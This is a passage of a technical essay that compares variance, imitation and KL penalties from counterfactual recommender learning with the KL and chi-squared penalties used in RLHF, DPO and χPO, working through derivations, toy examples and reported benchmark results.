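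POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models) applies this objective to softmax policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of features. The variance depends on all the records at once, which makes training on small batches difficult. POEM replaces it with an upper bound of the form A · Σ u_i + B · Σ u_i² + C, which is a sum over records, and recomputes A, B and C after each pass through the log.

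Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four labeled datasets converted into logs. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per example over ten runs.

| Method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Capped IPS | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Training on the true labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

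POEM's improvement over capped IPS is statistically significant on every dataset but large only on TMC. The choice of optimizer can matter more than the penalty. On Scene, training with small batches raised capped IPS's average number of wrong labels from 1.193 to 1.519, while POEM with small batches averaged 1.143.

They also ran a pilot at Bloomberg on a system that picks an answer to a query or abstains. The rewards were users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the log had about 4,000 training records. POEM improved the estimated feedback by over 30% compared with the existing system, while IPS without the variance penalty made it 3.5% worse. Both figures are IPS estimates from about 500 held-out records, since nobody deployed the new policies.

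This penalty applies to imprecise estimates, so a policy can depart from the log without being penalized. A policy that avoids every logged action has weighted rewards that are all zero, so its variance is zero. It ranks below other policies only because its estimated value is also zero, and it can still rank first if λ is too large. In the example with four users, the policy that copies the log also has zero variance, because each of its weighted rewards is 10. The variance penalty therefore does not prevent the purest form of propensity overfitting.

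### The logging policy as a prior

*Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (London and Sandler, 2019) derives a different penalty from PAC-Bayesian theory, which gives guarantees for predictors drawn at random from a distribution. The theory requires a prior distribution P over decision rules, fixed before seeing the data, but allows any choice of posterior distribution Q afterward. The guarantee weakens as the KL divergence from P to Q grows. The prior can be the logging policy, because it must not depend on the data but may have generated them.

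Let V̂_τ be the IPS estimate with a floor of τ under the propensities, and let K = KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(n/δ). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

V(π_Q) ≥ V̂_τ − √( 2 · (1/τ − V̂_τ) · K / (τ(n − 1)) ) − 2K / (τ(n − 1))

To make this usable, London and Sandler assume that both policies are softmax policies with Gaussian uncertainty about their parameters. If θ and θ₀ are the average parameters of the new policy and the logging policy, σ² and σ₀² the variances, and d the number of parameters,

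KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2σ₀²) + (d/2) · ln(σ₀²/σ²)

Only the squared distance depends on θ, which suggests maximizing

V̂_τ(π_θ) − λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Logging policy regularization (LPR) uses an L2 penalty to pull the parameters toward those of the logging policy. Ordinary L2 regularization pulls them toward zero, where a softmax policy chooses uniformly at random.

The theory motivates the form of the penalty but gives little information about actual performance. For the clothing dataset London and Sandler used, with 59,000 records, their floor of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound subtracts about 2.2 from the estimated value even when Q equals P, although no policy's value can exceed 1. They chose λ by cross-validation.

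In the experiments, a logging policy trained on 1,000 labeled images guessed the labels of the remaining images, and the log recorded whether each guess was right. The images came from Fashion-MNIST, which contains ten kinds of clothing, and CIFAR-100, which contains a hundred kinds of object. The table shows the average reward over ten logs.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.512 | 0.377 |
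| IPS with L2 regularization | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| POEM | 0.806 | 0.334 |
| IPS with LPR | 0.796 | 0.555 |
| Weighted log-likelihood with LPR | 0.798 | 0.614 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the differences between POEM and the two LPR methods are not statistically significant. On CIFAR-100, POEM did worse than the logging policy, while LPR did far better. I think much of this is due to the information in θ₀, because the logging policy learned from true labels, while POEM had to learn the same information from right-or-wrong feedback.

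LPR's benefit depends on how good the logging policy is. Its advantage over L2 regularization disappeared as London and Sandler made the logging policy more random, and LPR did worse than L2 when the logging policy was worse than random guessing. LPR also worked when the logging policy's parameters θ₀ were estimated from the log.

### Adding the likelihood of logged actions

The simplest of the three penalties needs neither propensities nor the old policy's parameters. Ma and colleagues, in their paper on imitation-regularized learning, add to the learning objective

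ε · (1/n) · Σ_i log w_i

The new policy affects this term only through log π(a_i|x_i), so maximizing the term raises the likelihood of the logged actions. Its expected value is −ε · KL(μ ‖ π), so it penalizes the KL divergence averaged over the logging policy's actions.

Their theorem connects this divergence to the variance of IPS. Consider the estimated improvement over the logging policy, (1/n) · Σ (w_i − 1) · r_i, with rewards between 0 and R. Then

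Var(estimated improvement) ≤ (R²/n) · ( 2 · KL(μ ‖ π) + B )

Expanding −log w to second order around w = 1 gives KL(μ ‖ π) ≈ ½ · E[(w − 1)²]. The linear term averages to zero because the weights average 1. B is an assumed bound on the error of this approximation.

The theorem's usefulness depends on B. For the three-item policy that solves the KL-regularized objective at β = 0.1, the variance of the weights is 8.0 but twice the KL divergence is only 1.9, so B must account for the rest. The theorem therefore justifies imitation as a substitute for variance control near the logging policy, but it provides little information about policies far from that policy.

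Ma and colleagues tested the method on the Criteo advertising log, which has very large weights. With weights capped at 500, they measured the improvement in clicks per 10,000 advertisements over a policy that only imitates the log. The table shows 95% confidence intervals.

| Policy | Improvement over imitation |
|---|---|
| Original logging policy | 0.1 to 1.8 |
| POEM | −1.0 to 1.1 |
| Capped IPS | −0.6 to 1.9 |
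| Imitation-regularized | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| Imitation-regularized, always taking the most probable action | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| Imitation only, always taking the most probable action | 0.2 to 2.4 |

The regularized policy has the narrowest interval, which is consistent with the theorem. But the method in the last row doesn't use rewards and does nearly as well as the best method, so these data are weak evidence that the regularized policy learned much from the clicks.

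Even the best imitation still had an estimated KL divergence of 0.35 from the logging policy, because the logging policy used features missing from the published data. Preference training avoids this problem when it starts from the reference policy, since the initial divergence is zero.

For a flexible model, the imitation term can make propensity overfitting worse. In the example with four users and ten items, copying the log gives every record a weight of 10, so the estimate of KL(μ ‖ π) is −log 10, or about −2.3. A true KL divergence can't be negative, but this negative estimate turns the penalty into a bonus for memorizing the log. If the log contains the probabilities of all ten items on each visit, the learner can compute the divergence exactly, and the penalty for copying is then infinite.

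### The two directions of KL divergence

The RLHF penalty swaps the two policies:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_a π(a|x) · log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) )

KL(μ ‖ π) = Σ_a μ(a|x) · log( μ(a|x) / π(a|x) )

Researchers usually call the RLHF version the reverse KL and the imitation version the forward KL. DPO targets the same optimum as RLHF and so inherits the reverse KL, but Raheja and Pochhi note that the constraint holds only at that optimum, not earlier in training.

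The three-item example shows the difference, again with the true rewards and with the logging policy as the reference. The table lists the policies that optimize the RLHF objective under a strong and a weak penalty, followed by the policy that always shows C.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.67, 0.26, 0.07 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.66 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Importance weight of C | 1.4 | 13 | 20 |
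| Expected reward | 0.555 | 0.782 | 0.900 |
| KL(π ‖ μ), the RLHF direction | 0.0051 | 1.41 | 3.00 |
| KL(μ ‖ π), the imitation direction | 0.0046 | 0.96 | infinite |
| Half the variance of the weights | 0.0056 | 4.0 | 9.5 |

At β = 1 the policy hardly moves, and all three measures nearly agree. This is why the recommender papers can arrive at similar advice from different premises. At β = 0.1 the measures differ by a factor of four. (The last row is half the chi-squared divergence, which some methods use as a penalty in its own right.)

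The two KL directions also depend mainly on different actions. At β = 0.1, C's rise adds 1.72 to KL(π ‖ μ), and the falls of A and B subtract 0.31. In KL(μ ‖ π), A's fall adds 0.99 and B's adds 0.10, while C's rise subtracts 0.13. So the RLHF penalty is mainly for producing responses that the old policy rarely produced, and the imitation penalty is mainly for giving up responses that it often produced.

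An imitation penalty of strength ε also has an exact solution:

π(a|x) = ε · μ(a|x) / (c − r(x,a))

The constant c lies just above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. With ε = 0.1 the policy is 0.17, 0.08 and 0.75, not very different from RLHF's. The two policies differ much more when both penalties are weakened to 0.01. Imitation still gives A a probability of 0.017, whereas RLHF gives it about 6 × 10^-17.

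Suppose a policy moves 10% of its probability to a response that the old policy gives one time in a million, taking it proportionally from all the others. KL(π ‖ μ) is then 1.06, but KL(μ ‖ π) is only 0.105. Imitation limits how much probability can leave the logged responses, but hardly restricts where that probability goes.

An SFT term added to the DPO loss penalizes divergence in the same direction as imitation learning. If the term covered both responses in every pair, and the logging policy μ had written them all, it would estimate KL(μ ‖ π) up to a constant. Developers usually apply it only to the preferred responses. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) describes this as minimizing the forward KL from the distribution of preferred responses.

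That distribution can be very close to the old policy. In the three-item example, the preferred responses are 68% A, 26% B and 6% C, because labelers who prefer C to A only 60% of the time can't do much about C's rarity. The SFT term is then an anchor to the log with a slight tilt toward better responses. It directly counteracts likelihood displacement. (A worst-case argument about uncertain rewards leads to the same term.)

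In discussions of forgetting, "forward KL" and "reverse KL" describe the distance to a new target, not the distance from the old policy, which causes some confusion. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) writes SFT as minimizing the forward KL from an optimal policy, and KL-regularized reinforcement learning as minimizing the reverse KL to it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that SFT preserves less of the old behavior, even though forward KL spreads probability over everything the target does. SFT on new answers moves probability away from the model's earlier behavior to cover the new target, while reinforcement learning can shift one part of the policy and leave the rest alone. This argument does not apply to imitating the old policy's own answers, because the old behavior is then the target.

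Two recent comparisons favor the reverse KL in online training. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tested both directions as a penalty on distance from the policy that produced the current samples. The forward KL gave steadier learning curves but consistently lower final performance. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared penalties relative to the reference policy on mathematics, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the reverse KL again did better. Both papers suggest similar explanations, namely that the forward KL keeps the policy spread out for longer than is useful. Neither comparison used a fixed log, where the forward KL has a practical advantage because the learner can estimate it without sampling from the new policy.

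### What the penalty is for

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL term, which are to keep the reward model accurate and the responses varied. Both already appear in two early RLHF papers, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). In one of the 2019 paper's tasks, the KL term also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only the style of a continuation. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), the idea of using KL regularization to retain what a model learned in pretraining goes back to 2017.

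For a comparison with recommenders, it helps to separate three purposes.

The recommender penalties are meant to control estimation error. Weighted rewards from an old log become noisy as the policy moves away from the one that produced the log. Online RLHF mostly avoids this by drawing fresh samples, but the problem returns when it reuses a batch for several updates. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) is unusually close to the recommender case because it penalizes the KL divergence from the policy that generated the batch, not from an SFT model. Without that penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks with a rare reward at the very end, and its error rose during training.

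*Keeping the reward model within its range* matters whenever a learned model supplies the rewards, both for language models and for recommenders that fit a regression to their logs. The coverage bound from the previous section applies to both. Here the average has to run over the new policy, because the relevant errors are those the reward model makes on that policy's responses.

*Preserving fluency and earlier skills* has no real counterpart in the recommender literature. A recommender does not need to write grammatical text to show an item. Its click log also covers its whole task, whereas a preference set covers a small part of what a language model can do, and its labels may provide no information about the rest. The closest case is LPR's success on CIFAR-100, where it preserved knowledge that the log could not easily replace, but that knowledge concerned the same task as the log.

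These purposes call for different anchors. Estimation error depends on distance from the policy that produced the samples, the reward model's reliability on distance from whatever produced its training responses, and the retention of skills on distance from a model that has them. In the simplest form of RLHF, the SFT model fills all three roles, so a single penalty is enough. When the preference data comes from 23 other models, as in Olmo 3, a policy can stay near the SFT model without staying near the data.

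The penalty's two purposes, limiting errors from scarce data and preserving the model's existing abilities, also call for different strengths as data accumulates. The CRM penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the coefficient in London and Sandler's theory shrinks roughly as 1/n. More preference data should similarly widen the range of outputs that the reward model can score reliably, and so allow a smaller β. But more preference data about summaries does not reduce the need to preserve the model's ability to translate. In practice, developers choose β by testing different values. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings were best at coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2.

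The KL penalty in RLHF also has a Bayesian interpretation, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) develops. The RLHF solution multiplies the reference policy by exp(r/β) and normalizes the result, just as Bayes' rule does with a prior and a likelihood. London and Sandler's prior is over policy parameters and expresses uncertainty about an estimate from a finite log. The RLHF prior is over responses, and it would shape the solution in the same way even if the rewards were known perfectly. That suits a penalty meant to preserve language, but not one meant to account for estimation error.

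### Does the penalty preserve skills?

*RL's Razor* (2025) offers the most direct evidence. Across training objectives and hyperparameters, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task, strongly predicted how much the model forgot. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained for safety and then fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence from the safety-trained model grew, though they fell less in larger models. These are correlations across runs, so more aggressive training could cause both the divergence and the forgetting.

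*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the loss of reward on an earlier task is bounded by a KL divergence averaged over that task's prompts and the old policy's responses to them. The imitation penalty is also an average over old behavior, but the usual RLHF penalty is averaged over the new policy's responses to the new prompts. The RLHF penalty can therefore prevent forgetting only if the new data resemble the old. For example, a penalty computed on chat prompts does not guarantee that the model will keep its performance on translation.

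I think the two findings are compatible. A model that changes a lot on new prompts has usually changed a lot elsewhere, because the same parameters determine its behavior on both. Divergence on the new task is therefore a good warning sign, but keeping it small doesn't ensure that the model keeps its old skills. Replaying old prompts would address the problem more directly, but it requires storing them and running the old model on them.

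### Dropping or weakening the KL term

Many developers of reasoning models stopped using the penalty in 2025. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports good results both from projects that left it out, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo, and from projects that kept it, including Light-R1 and Logic-RL. Skywork-OR1's developers compared both options on a 7-billion-parameter model. With the penalty, the policy soon returned to the reference, and its score on a mathematics competition stopped improving.

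The separate purposes explain much of this. These projects reward answers that a program can check, so there is no learned reward model whose range the policy could leave. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that with such rewards the KL term may be unnecessary and may even restrict learning too much. Fresh samples and PPO-style clipping deal with most of the estimation error. The remaining purpose is to preserve language and skills, and researchers who measure only mathematics won't notice their loss.

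*APO* (2025) did measure other skills, in models that handle images and text. The model learned faster and did better on visual mathematics problems without the penalty, but did consistently better on general benchmarks with it. This fits the idea that the penalty's remaining function is to protect skills outside the training task.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective does not depend on the reference policy. When a program marks each answer right or wrong, every policy that is always right has the same value, whether it writes clear explanations or gibberish that ends in the correct number. A small positive β breaks the tie, and as β approaches zero, the solution approaches the reference policy restricted to its correct answers.

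Others keep a penalty but change its reference or its form. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) defends the KL term for long training runs and observes that arguments for removing it often concern base models that have had no SFT. Because the term can eventually dominate the loss, the developers periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy. Each reset reduces the protection of the original skills, since the policy may then drift by the same amount again. Ackermann and colleagues, who also move the reference after each round, say that this effectively weakens the penalty. They checked whether better tuning of β alone would explain their gains, and found that it improved ordinary PPO but did not match their full method.

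*Magistral* (2025) reports that Mistral's team tried using a moving average of the policy as the reference for its reasoning model, but found that adjusting PPO's upper clipping limit was a simpler way to keep responses varied. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) reduces the penalty at tokens where the original model was uncertain, which worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), the reference model makes minimal corrections to the policy's outputs, and the penalty tightens only when those outputs get worse. The paper reports higher rewards and stable training in dialogue and code, even when the policy is far from the reference model. For dialogue, higher reward alone doesn't show that the responses improved, because reward also rises in the early stages of over-optimization.

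None of this gives much support for dropping the penalty in offline preference training. The responses were collected earlier, nobody checks the new ones, and the pairs don't cover most of the model's skills, so all three purposes of the penalty still apply. Removing π_ref from the DPO loss is equivalent to using a reference policy that gives every response the same probability, so there is still an anchor. In the three-item example at β = 0.1, the solution would then be 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94. That does no harm when all three items are good, but almost all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and only the starting point and the limited length of training would keep the model near fluent text.

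A weaker penalty can still help. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes experiments in which reducing β in DPO raised a Mistral 7B model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.36 to 16.25, but reducing it further lowered the score. Replacing the reference with a stronger, compatible model raised the score to 20.25, but an incompatible reference, such as Llama 3, gave worse results. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β separately for each preference pair during training.

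## Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Offline preference training usually includes a KL penalty, but models trained this way still over-optimize. Huang and colleagues argue that this happens because the algorithm uses the data badly, rather than because the data lacks information. In their account, the KL divergence too weakly penalizes moving probability to responses the data hardly covers. They replace it with the chi-squared divergence, which recommender researchers already knew under another name.

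### One quantity with three names

The chi-squared divergence is the logging policy's average of (w − 1)². Expanding the square gives

Σ_a μ · (w − 1)² = Σ_a μ · w² − 2 · Σ_a μ · w + Σ_a μ

The first sum on the right is the coverage coefficient C. In the second, μ · w is just π, which sums to 1, and the third sum is also 1. The right-hand side is therefore C − 1. The left-hand side is also the variance of the weights, because their average is 1. So

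Var_μ(w) = χ²(π ‖ μ) = C(π) − 1

The identity survives averaging over contexts, because the weights average 1 in each context separately.

For the three-item policy that always shows item C, all three expressions equal 19. If every reward were 1, the standard error of the IPS estimate from 1,000 visits would be √(19/1000), or 0.138, close to the 0.131 that the actual click rates give. In language model theory, the bound √(C · mean squared error) uses the same number to limit how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Keeping C small therefore limits both the noise from the weights in a recommender and the effect of an unreliable reward model on a language model. This part of the comparison is exact, provided that the reference policy produced the preference data.

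POEM's variance penalty is not exactly the chi-squared divergence, because it depends on the sample. The policy that copies the log of four users incurs no variance penalty, but its chi-squared divergence is 9.

In 2018, Wu and Wang proposed a recommender method that penalizes a divergence instead of the sample variance. It uses the family of f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π ‖ μ) = Σ_a μ(a|x) · f(w)

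for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(z) = z · log z gives the RLHF penalty KL(π ‖ μ), −log z gives the imitation penalty KL(μ ‖ π), and (z − 1)² gives chi-squared. Their method didn't compute the divergence directly. It trained a second network, as in a generative adversarial network, to estimate a lower bound on it. Bakker, Gupta and Oosterhuis (2024), in *A Simpler Alternative to Variational Regularized Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, could not reproduce the original results. The adversarial version did not work as expected in their experiments, and a direct approximation of the divergence worked better. That is a problem with the estimator rather than with the penalty, and language models mostly avoid it, because anyone with access to both models can compute the ratio for any given response.

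### Where KL and chi-squared part

The approximation that Ma and colleagues used for their imitation penalty holds only near the logging policy. In the three-item example, KL(μ ‖ π) and half the chi-squared divergence are nearly equal at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the KL divergence is only 0.96, while half the chi-squared divergence is 4.0.

The direction used in RLHF, KL(π ‖ μ), has the same weakness. By Jensen's inequality, it is at most log C, so a large KL divergence guarantees a large coverage coefficient, but the coefficient can also be large when the KL divergence is small. The earlier example policy, which moves 10% of its probability to a response that the old policy gives one time in a million, has a KL divergence of only 1.06 but a coverage coefficient of about 10,000.

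Suppose a reward model is perfect except on that one response, which it overrates by 1. Its root-mean-square error on the old policy's responses is 0.001, too small for a validation set to detect. But the model overestimates the new policy's average reward by 0.1, which is 100 times that error, and 100 is the square root of 10,000. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for this move is 0.106, only slightly more than the false reward, and a slightly smaller β would make the penalty less than the false reward.

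The difference is easiest to see in what each penalty charges per response. Leaving out constants, the two objectives are

KL: Σ_a π(a|x) · ( r(x,a) − β · log w )

Chi-squared: Σ_a π(a|x) · ( r(x,a) − β · w )

For the response above, w is 100,000 and log w is 11.5. Each further tenfold rise in the response's probability adds only about 2.3 to log w, even though there is still just as little evidence for the response.

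Switching from a KL to a chi-squared penalty gains little when the log covers every action reasonably well. In the three-item example, the KL solution at β = 0.1 earns 0.782 with a coverage coefficient of 9.0. The best policy with the same coefficient, which a chi-squared penalty would produce, earns 0.795.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues build the new penalty into a version of DPO, called χPO. The derivation follows DPO's. For a smooth f, maximizing the expected reward minus β · D_f, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, gives

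r(x,a) = β · f′(w) + a constant for each prompt

whenever the solution gives the response a positive probability. For KL, f′ is log z plus a constant, which is how DPO gets its log ratio. For half the chi-squared divergence, f′(z) = z − 1, so the obvious step is to put the plain ratio where DPO has its logarithm.

That fails because a chi-squared penalty can push a probability all the way to zero. In the three-item example with half the chi-squared divergence and β = 0.04, the solution gives B a probability of 0.52, C 0.48 and A exactly zero. Any reward for A below about 0.517 leads to this same policy, so A's reward can't be read off from it, and the DPO derivation needs to read it off. A KL term prevents this, because the slope of z · log z falls without limit as z approaches zero. The χPO penalty is therefore half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence, and the resulting link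 function is

φ(z) = z + log z

In theory, the amount of KL does not matter. Replacing log z with γ · log z gives the same guarantee for any 0 < γ ≤ 1.

With R for the range of the rewards, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( clip( β · φ(w_w) − β · φ(w_l), −2R, 2R ) )

where w_w and w_l are the ratios of the preferred and rejected responses to the reference policy. Two rewards can't truly differ by more than R, so an implicit difference beyond 2R is certainly wrong, and the clipping stops a pair from pushing it any further.

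Inside the clipping range, with m for the difference of the two implicit rewards, one step moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(−m) · ( (1 + w_w) · ∇log π(a_w|x) − (1 + w_l) · ∇log π(a_l|x) )

DPO's gradient has 1 in place of the factors 1 + w_w and 1 + w_l. χPO therefore brings importance weights back into the gradient, but they don't correct for the data's origin. At the start of training both weights are 1, so each factor is 2 and the step is twice as large as a DPO step with the same β. Near the reference policy, χPO behaves like DPO with twice the β, so comparing the two at equal β isn't entirely fair to DPO.

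The new link also discourages likelihood displacement somewhat. When the preferred response has the larger ratio, halving both responses' probabilities shrinks w_w − w_l, which raises the χPO loss but leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Suppose β = 0.1 and the rejected response's ratio is one fiftieth of the preferred one's. The χPO loss is 0.478 if the preferred response has kept its original probability and 0.497 if it has lost half of it. This effect is small, and it disappears as both ratios approach zero.

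### How far a probability can rise

The weights average 1, so at least one response has a weight of at most 1, and therefore a link value φ(w) of at most 1. Rewards differ by at most R, so link values differ by at most R/β, and no link value can exceed 1 + R/β. For any weight above 1 the logarithm is positive, so the weight can't exceed 1 + R/β either. For KL, the same argument limits log w to R/β, which allows weights up to exp(R/β).

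With R = 1, the largest possible rise in a response's probability is:

| β | KL penalty | Mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 11 times |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | 21 times |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10^43 times | 101 times |

At β = 0.05, the mixed penalty limits a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million to a probability of at most 0.002%, however badly the reward model overrates it. Under the KL penalty alone, its probability can rise to nearly 100%. Both penalties let a response's probability fall to exp(−R/β) of its original value, so χPO does not limit which responses can lose probability.

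Huang and colleagues credit earlier work on contextual bandits for the idea, but the regularizer in that work averages 1/μ under the new policy instead of π/μ. When the new policy is the same as the logging policy, this average equals the number of possible actions. That is 3 for the three-item site, but for a language model it is the number of possible responses, which is far too large for the regularizer to be usable.

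### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let V(π) be a policy's true expected reward, π* any policy we would like to match, and C its coverage coefficient. If the assumptions below hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that χPO finds satisfies, up to a constant factor,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≲ ε · √C + β · C + ε²/β

with ε² = L² · exp(4R) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and L limits the differences between implicit rewards. The bound holds for every π* at once. Its only coverage coefficient is that of π*, so this is a single-policy guarantee, whereas DPO's guarantees require all-policy coverage.

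The assumptions are that labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and R, and that the reference policy generated both responses in every pair. The model must also be able to represent the best policy under the mixed penalty, L must limit the implicit rewards of every policy under consideration, and training must find the best fit to the pairs.

The proof is a useful explanation of why chi-squared works where KL doesn't. Fitting the pairs makes the implicit reward accurate to about ε on the reference policy's own responses. For another policy with coverage coefficient C, the error can grow to about ε · √C, and for the trained policy that coefficient could be enormous. But the trained policy also maximizes the penalized objective under its own implicit reward, so training has already subtracted about (β/2) · C from that policy's score. The difference

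ε · √C − (β/2) · C

is never more than ε²/(2β), whatever C is. A chi-squared penalty outgrows the error that it is supposed to cover. DPO's policy likewise maximizes its own KL-penalized objective, but there the subtraction is only β times the KL divergence. In the one-in-a-million case, that sets 1.06 · β against a possible error of 100 · ε.

The best β for a given π* is ε/√C, which makes the bound proportional to ε · √C, but nobody knows C for the policy they hope to match. Setting β = ε doesn't require knowing C, but the bound is then proportional to ε · C, so for C = 9 the factor multiplying ε is 9 instead of 3. Huang and colleagues prove that in some settings a single β achieves the better rate for all policies at once, but it is unclear how to find that β from data.

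The guarantee also requires an impractical amount of data. With R = 1, L = 2, C = 10 and log(|Π|/δ) = 100, and ignoring constants, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 requires about 22 million pairs. For a large network, log |Π| would be much more than 100. Like London and Sandler's bound for recommenders, the theorem supports the form of the penalty but is little help in predicting how well a given model will do.

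One way to avoid the dependence on L is to fit a separate reward model r̂ and use reinforcement learning on

r̂(x,a) − β · w / (1 + η · w)

The penalty term never exceeds β/η, so η acts as a smooth version of the recommender's weight cap. With η = 0.1, a weight of 20 counts as 6.7 and no weight counts as more than 10. As with capping in IPS, this limit has a drawback. If β/η is smaller than the possible gain in estimated reward, a policy can improve its objective by moving entirely to an unseen response.

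Huang and colleagues show that without the Bradley-Terry assumption, no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee. If preferences can be cyclic, the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Their proof uses two problems that differ only in the labelers' preferences. In both, the reference policy covers a winning policy well, with a largest weight of 2, but every algorithm falls short by a fixed amount on at least one, however much data it has. Checking that no other policy beats a given one requires data about the alternatives, which the log may not contain. An iterative version of χPO, in which the policy plays against itself, still has a guarantee, but it needs more coverage.

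### An example with four responses

To compare the two methods on equal terms, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which both fit exactly the same reward and differ only in how they turn it into a policy. There is one prompt, n preference pairs and four responses:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
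| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

The learner knows that the rewards are either those in the third column or those in the fourth. With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in any pair. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and in the example the learner settles on the wrong one. It cannot find a₁, but it could still do well by always choosing a₀, which the data cover and which earns 0.5.

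These are the policies' true expected rewards for n = 100:

| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.416 | 0.393 |
| 0.1 | 0.201 | 0.467 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.474 |
| 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.440 |

The reference policy earns 0.255. At β = 0.05, DPO gives the worthless a₂ a probability of more than 99%, while χPO gives it 5%. With a strong penalty, DPO does slightly better than χPO, but a large β doesn't solve the problem in a version with a second prompt. In that version, the right response is only slightly better than the others, and a strong penalty keeps the policy from taking advantage of the difference. DPO's shortfall at its best β then shrinks no faster than 1/log n, compared with 1/√n for χPO. Starting from 1,000 pairs, halving these bounds takes about a million pairs for DPO and 4,000 for χPO. DPO with an added SFT term fails on the same example.

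The example also reproduces the fall in the probabilities of logged responses. DPO lowers the probability of every logged response whenever β is below 1/(2 · log n), which is 0.109 for n = 100. At β = 0.1, the probability of a₀ drops from 0.50 to 0.40 and that of a₃ from 0.49 to 0.003, although labelers preferred a₀ in most of its comparisons with a₃. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to function approximation, because the restricted set of possible rewards forces the learner to assign a high reward to one of the unseen responses. χPO raises the probability of a₀ to 0.93.

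This is a worst case, in which the learner breaks the tie in favor of the wrong rewards. If it had settled on the correct ones, DPO would earn 0.998 at β = 0.05 and χPO only 0.525. If the two choices are equally likely, both methods earn 0.50 on average. Pessimism here protects against a bad result but also gives up a good one. The case for pessimism is stronger with many unseen responses, as there always are for a language model. If a hundred of them looked equally promising and only one was good, a learner that committed to one would be wrong 99 times out of 100.

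### Tests on language models

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1b, a 1-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline, and the table shows average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
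| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO and DPO do not differ significantly at DPO's usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass over the data. The advantage of χPO is that it tolerates bad settings. In the two-pass runs, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while χPO kept improving until it leveled off and stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence.

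The doubled step size at equal β can't explain this. After four passes, χPO at β = 0.005 still had a higher win rate than DPO at β = 0.05 (51.6% versus 38.0%), though its nominal penalty was a tenth as large. But χPO doesn't eliminate over-optimization. At β = 0.05, its win rate fell by eight points between the second and fourth passes. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the best fit to the data, because repeated passes can still overfit the labels.

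Other groups have since tested the method on larger models. Nguyen and colleagues found that on a 3-billion-parameter model, it avoided DPO's decline on Reddit summaries but did no better than DPO on dialogue. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, PEPO, on UltraFeedback. PEPO trains several small add-ons to one model on separate parts of the data and favors responses that all of them give a high probability. The table shows each method's win rate over the initial model on AlpacaEval 2 at its best point in training.

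| Model | PEPO (%) | χPO (%) | DPO with SFT term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

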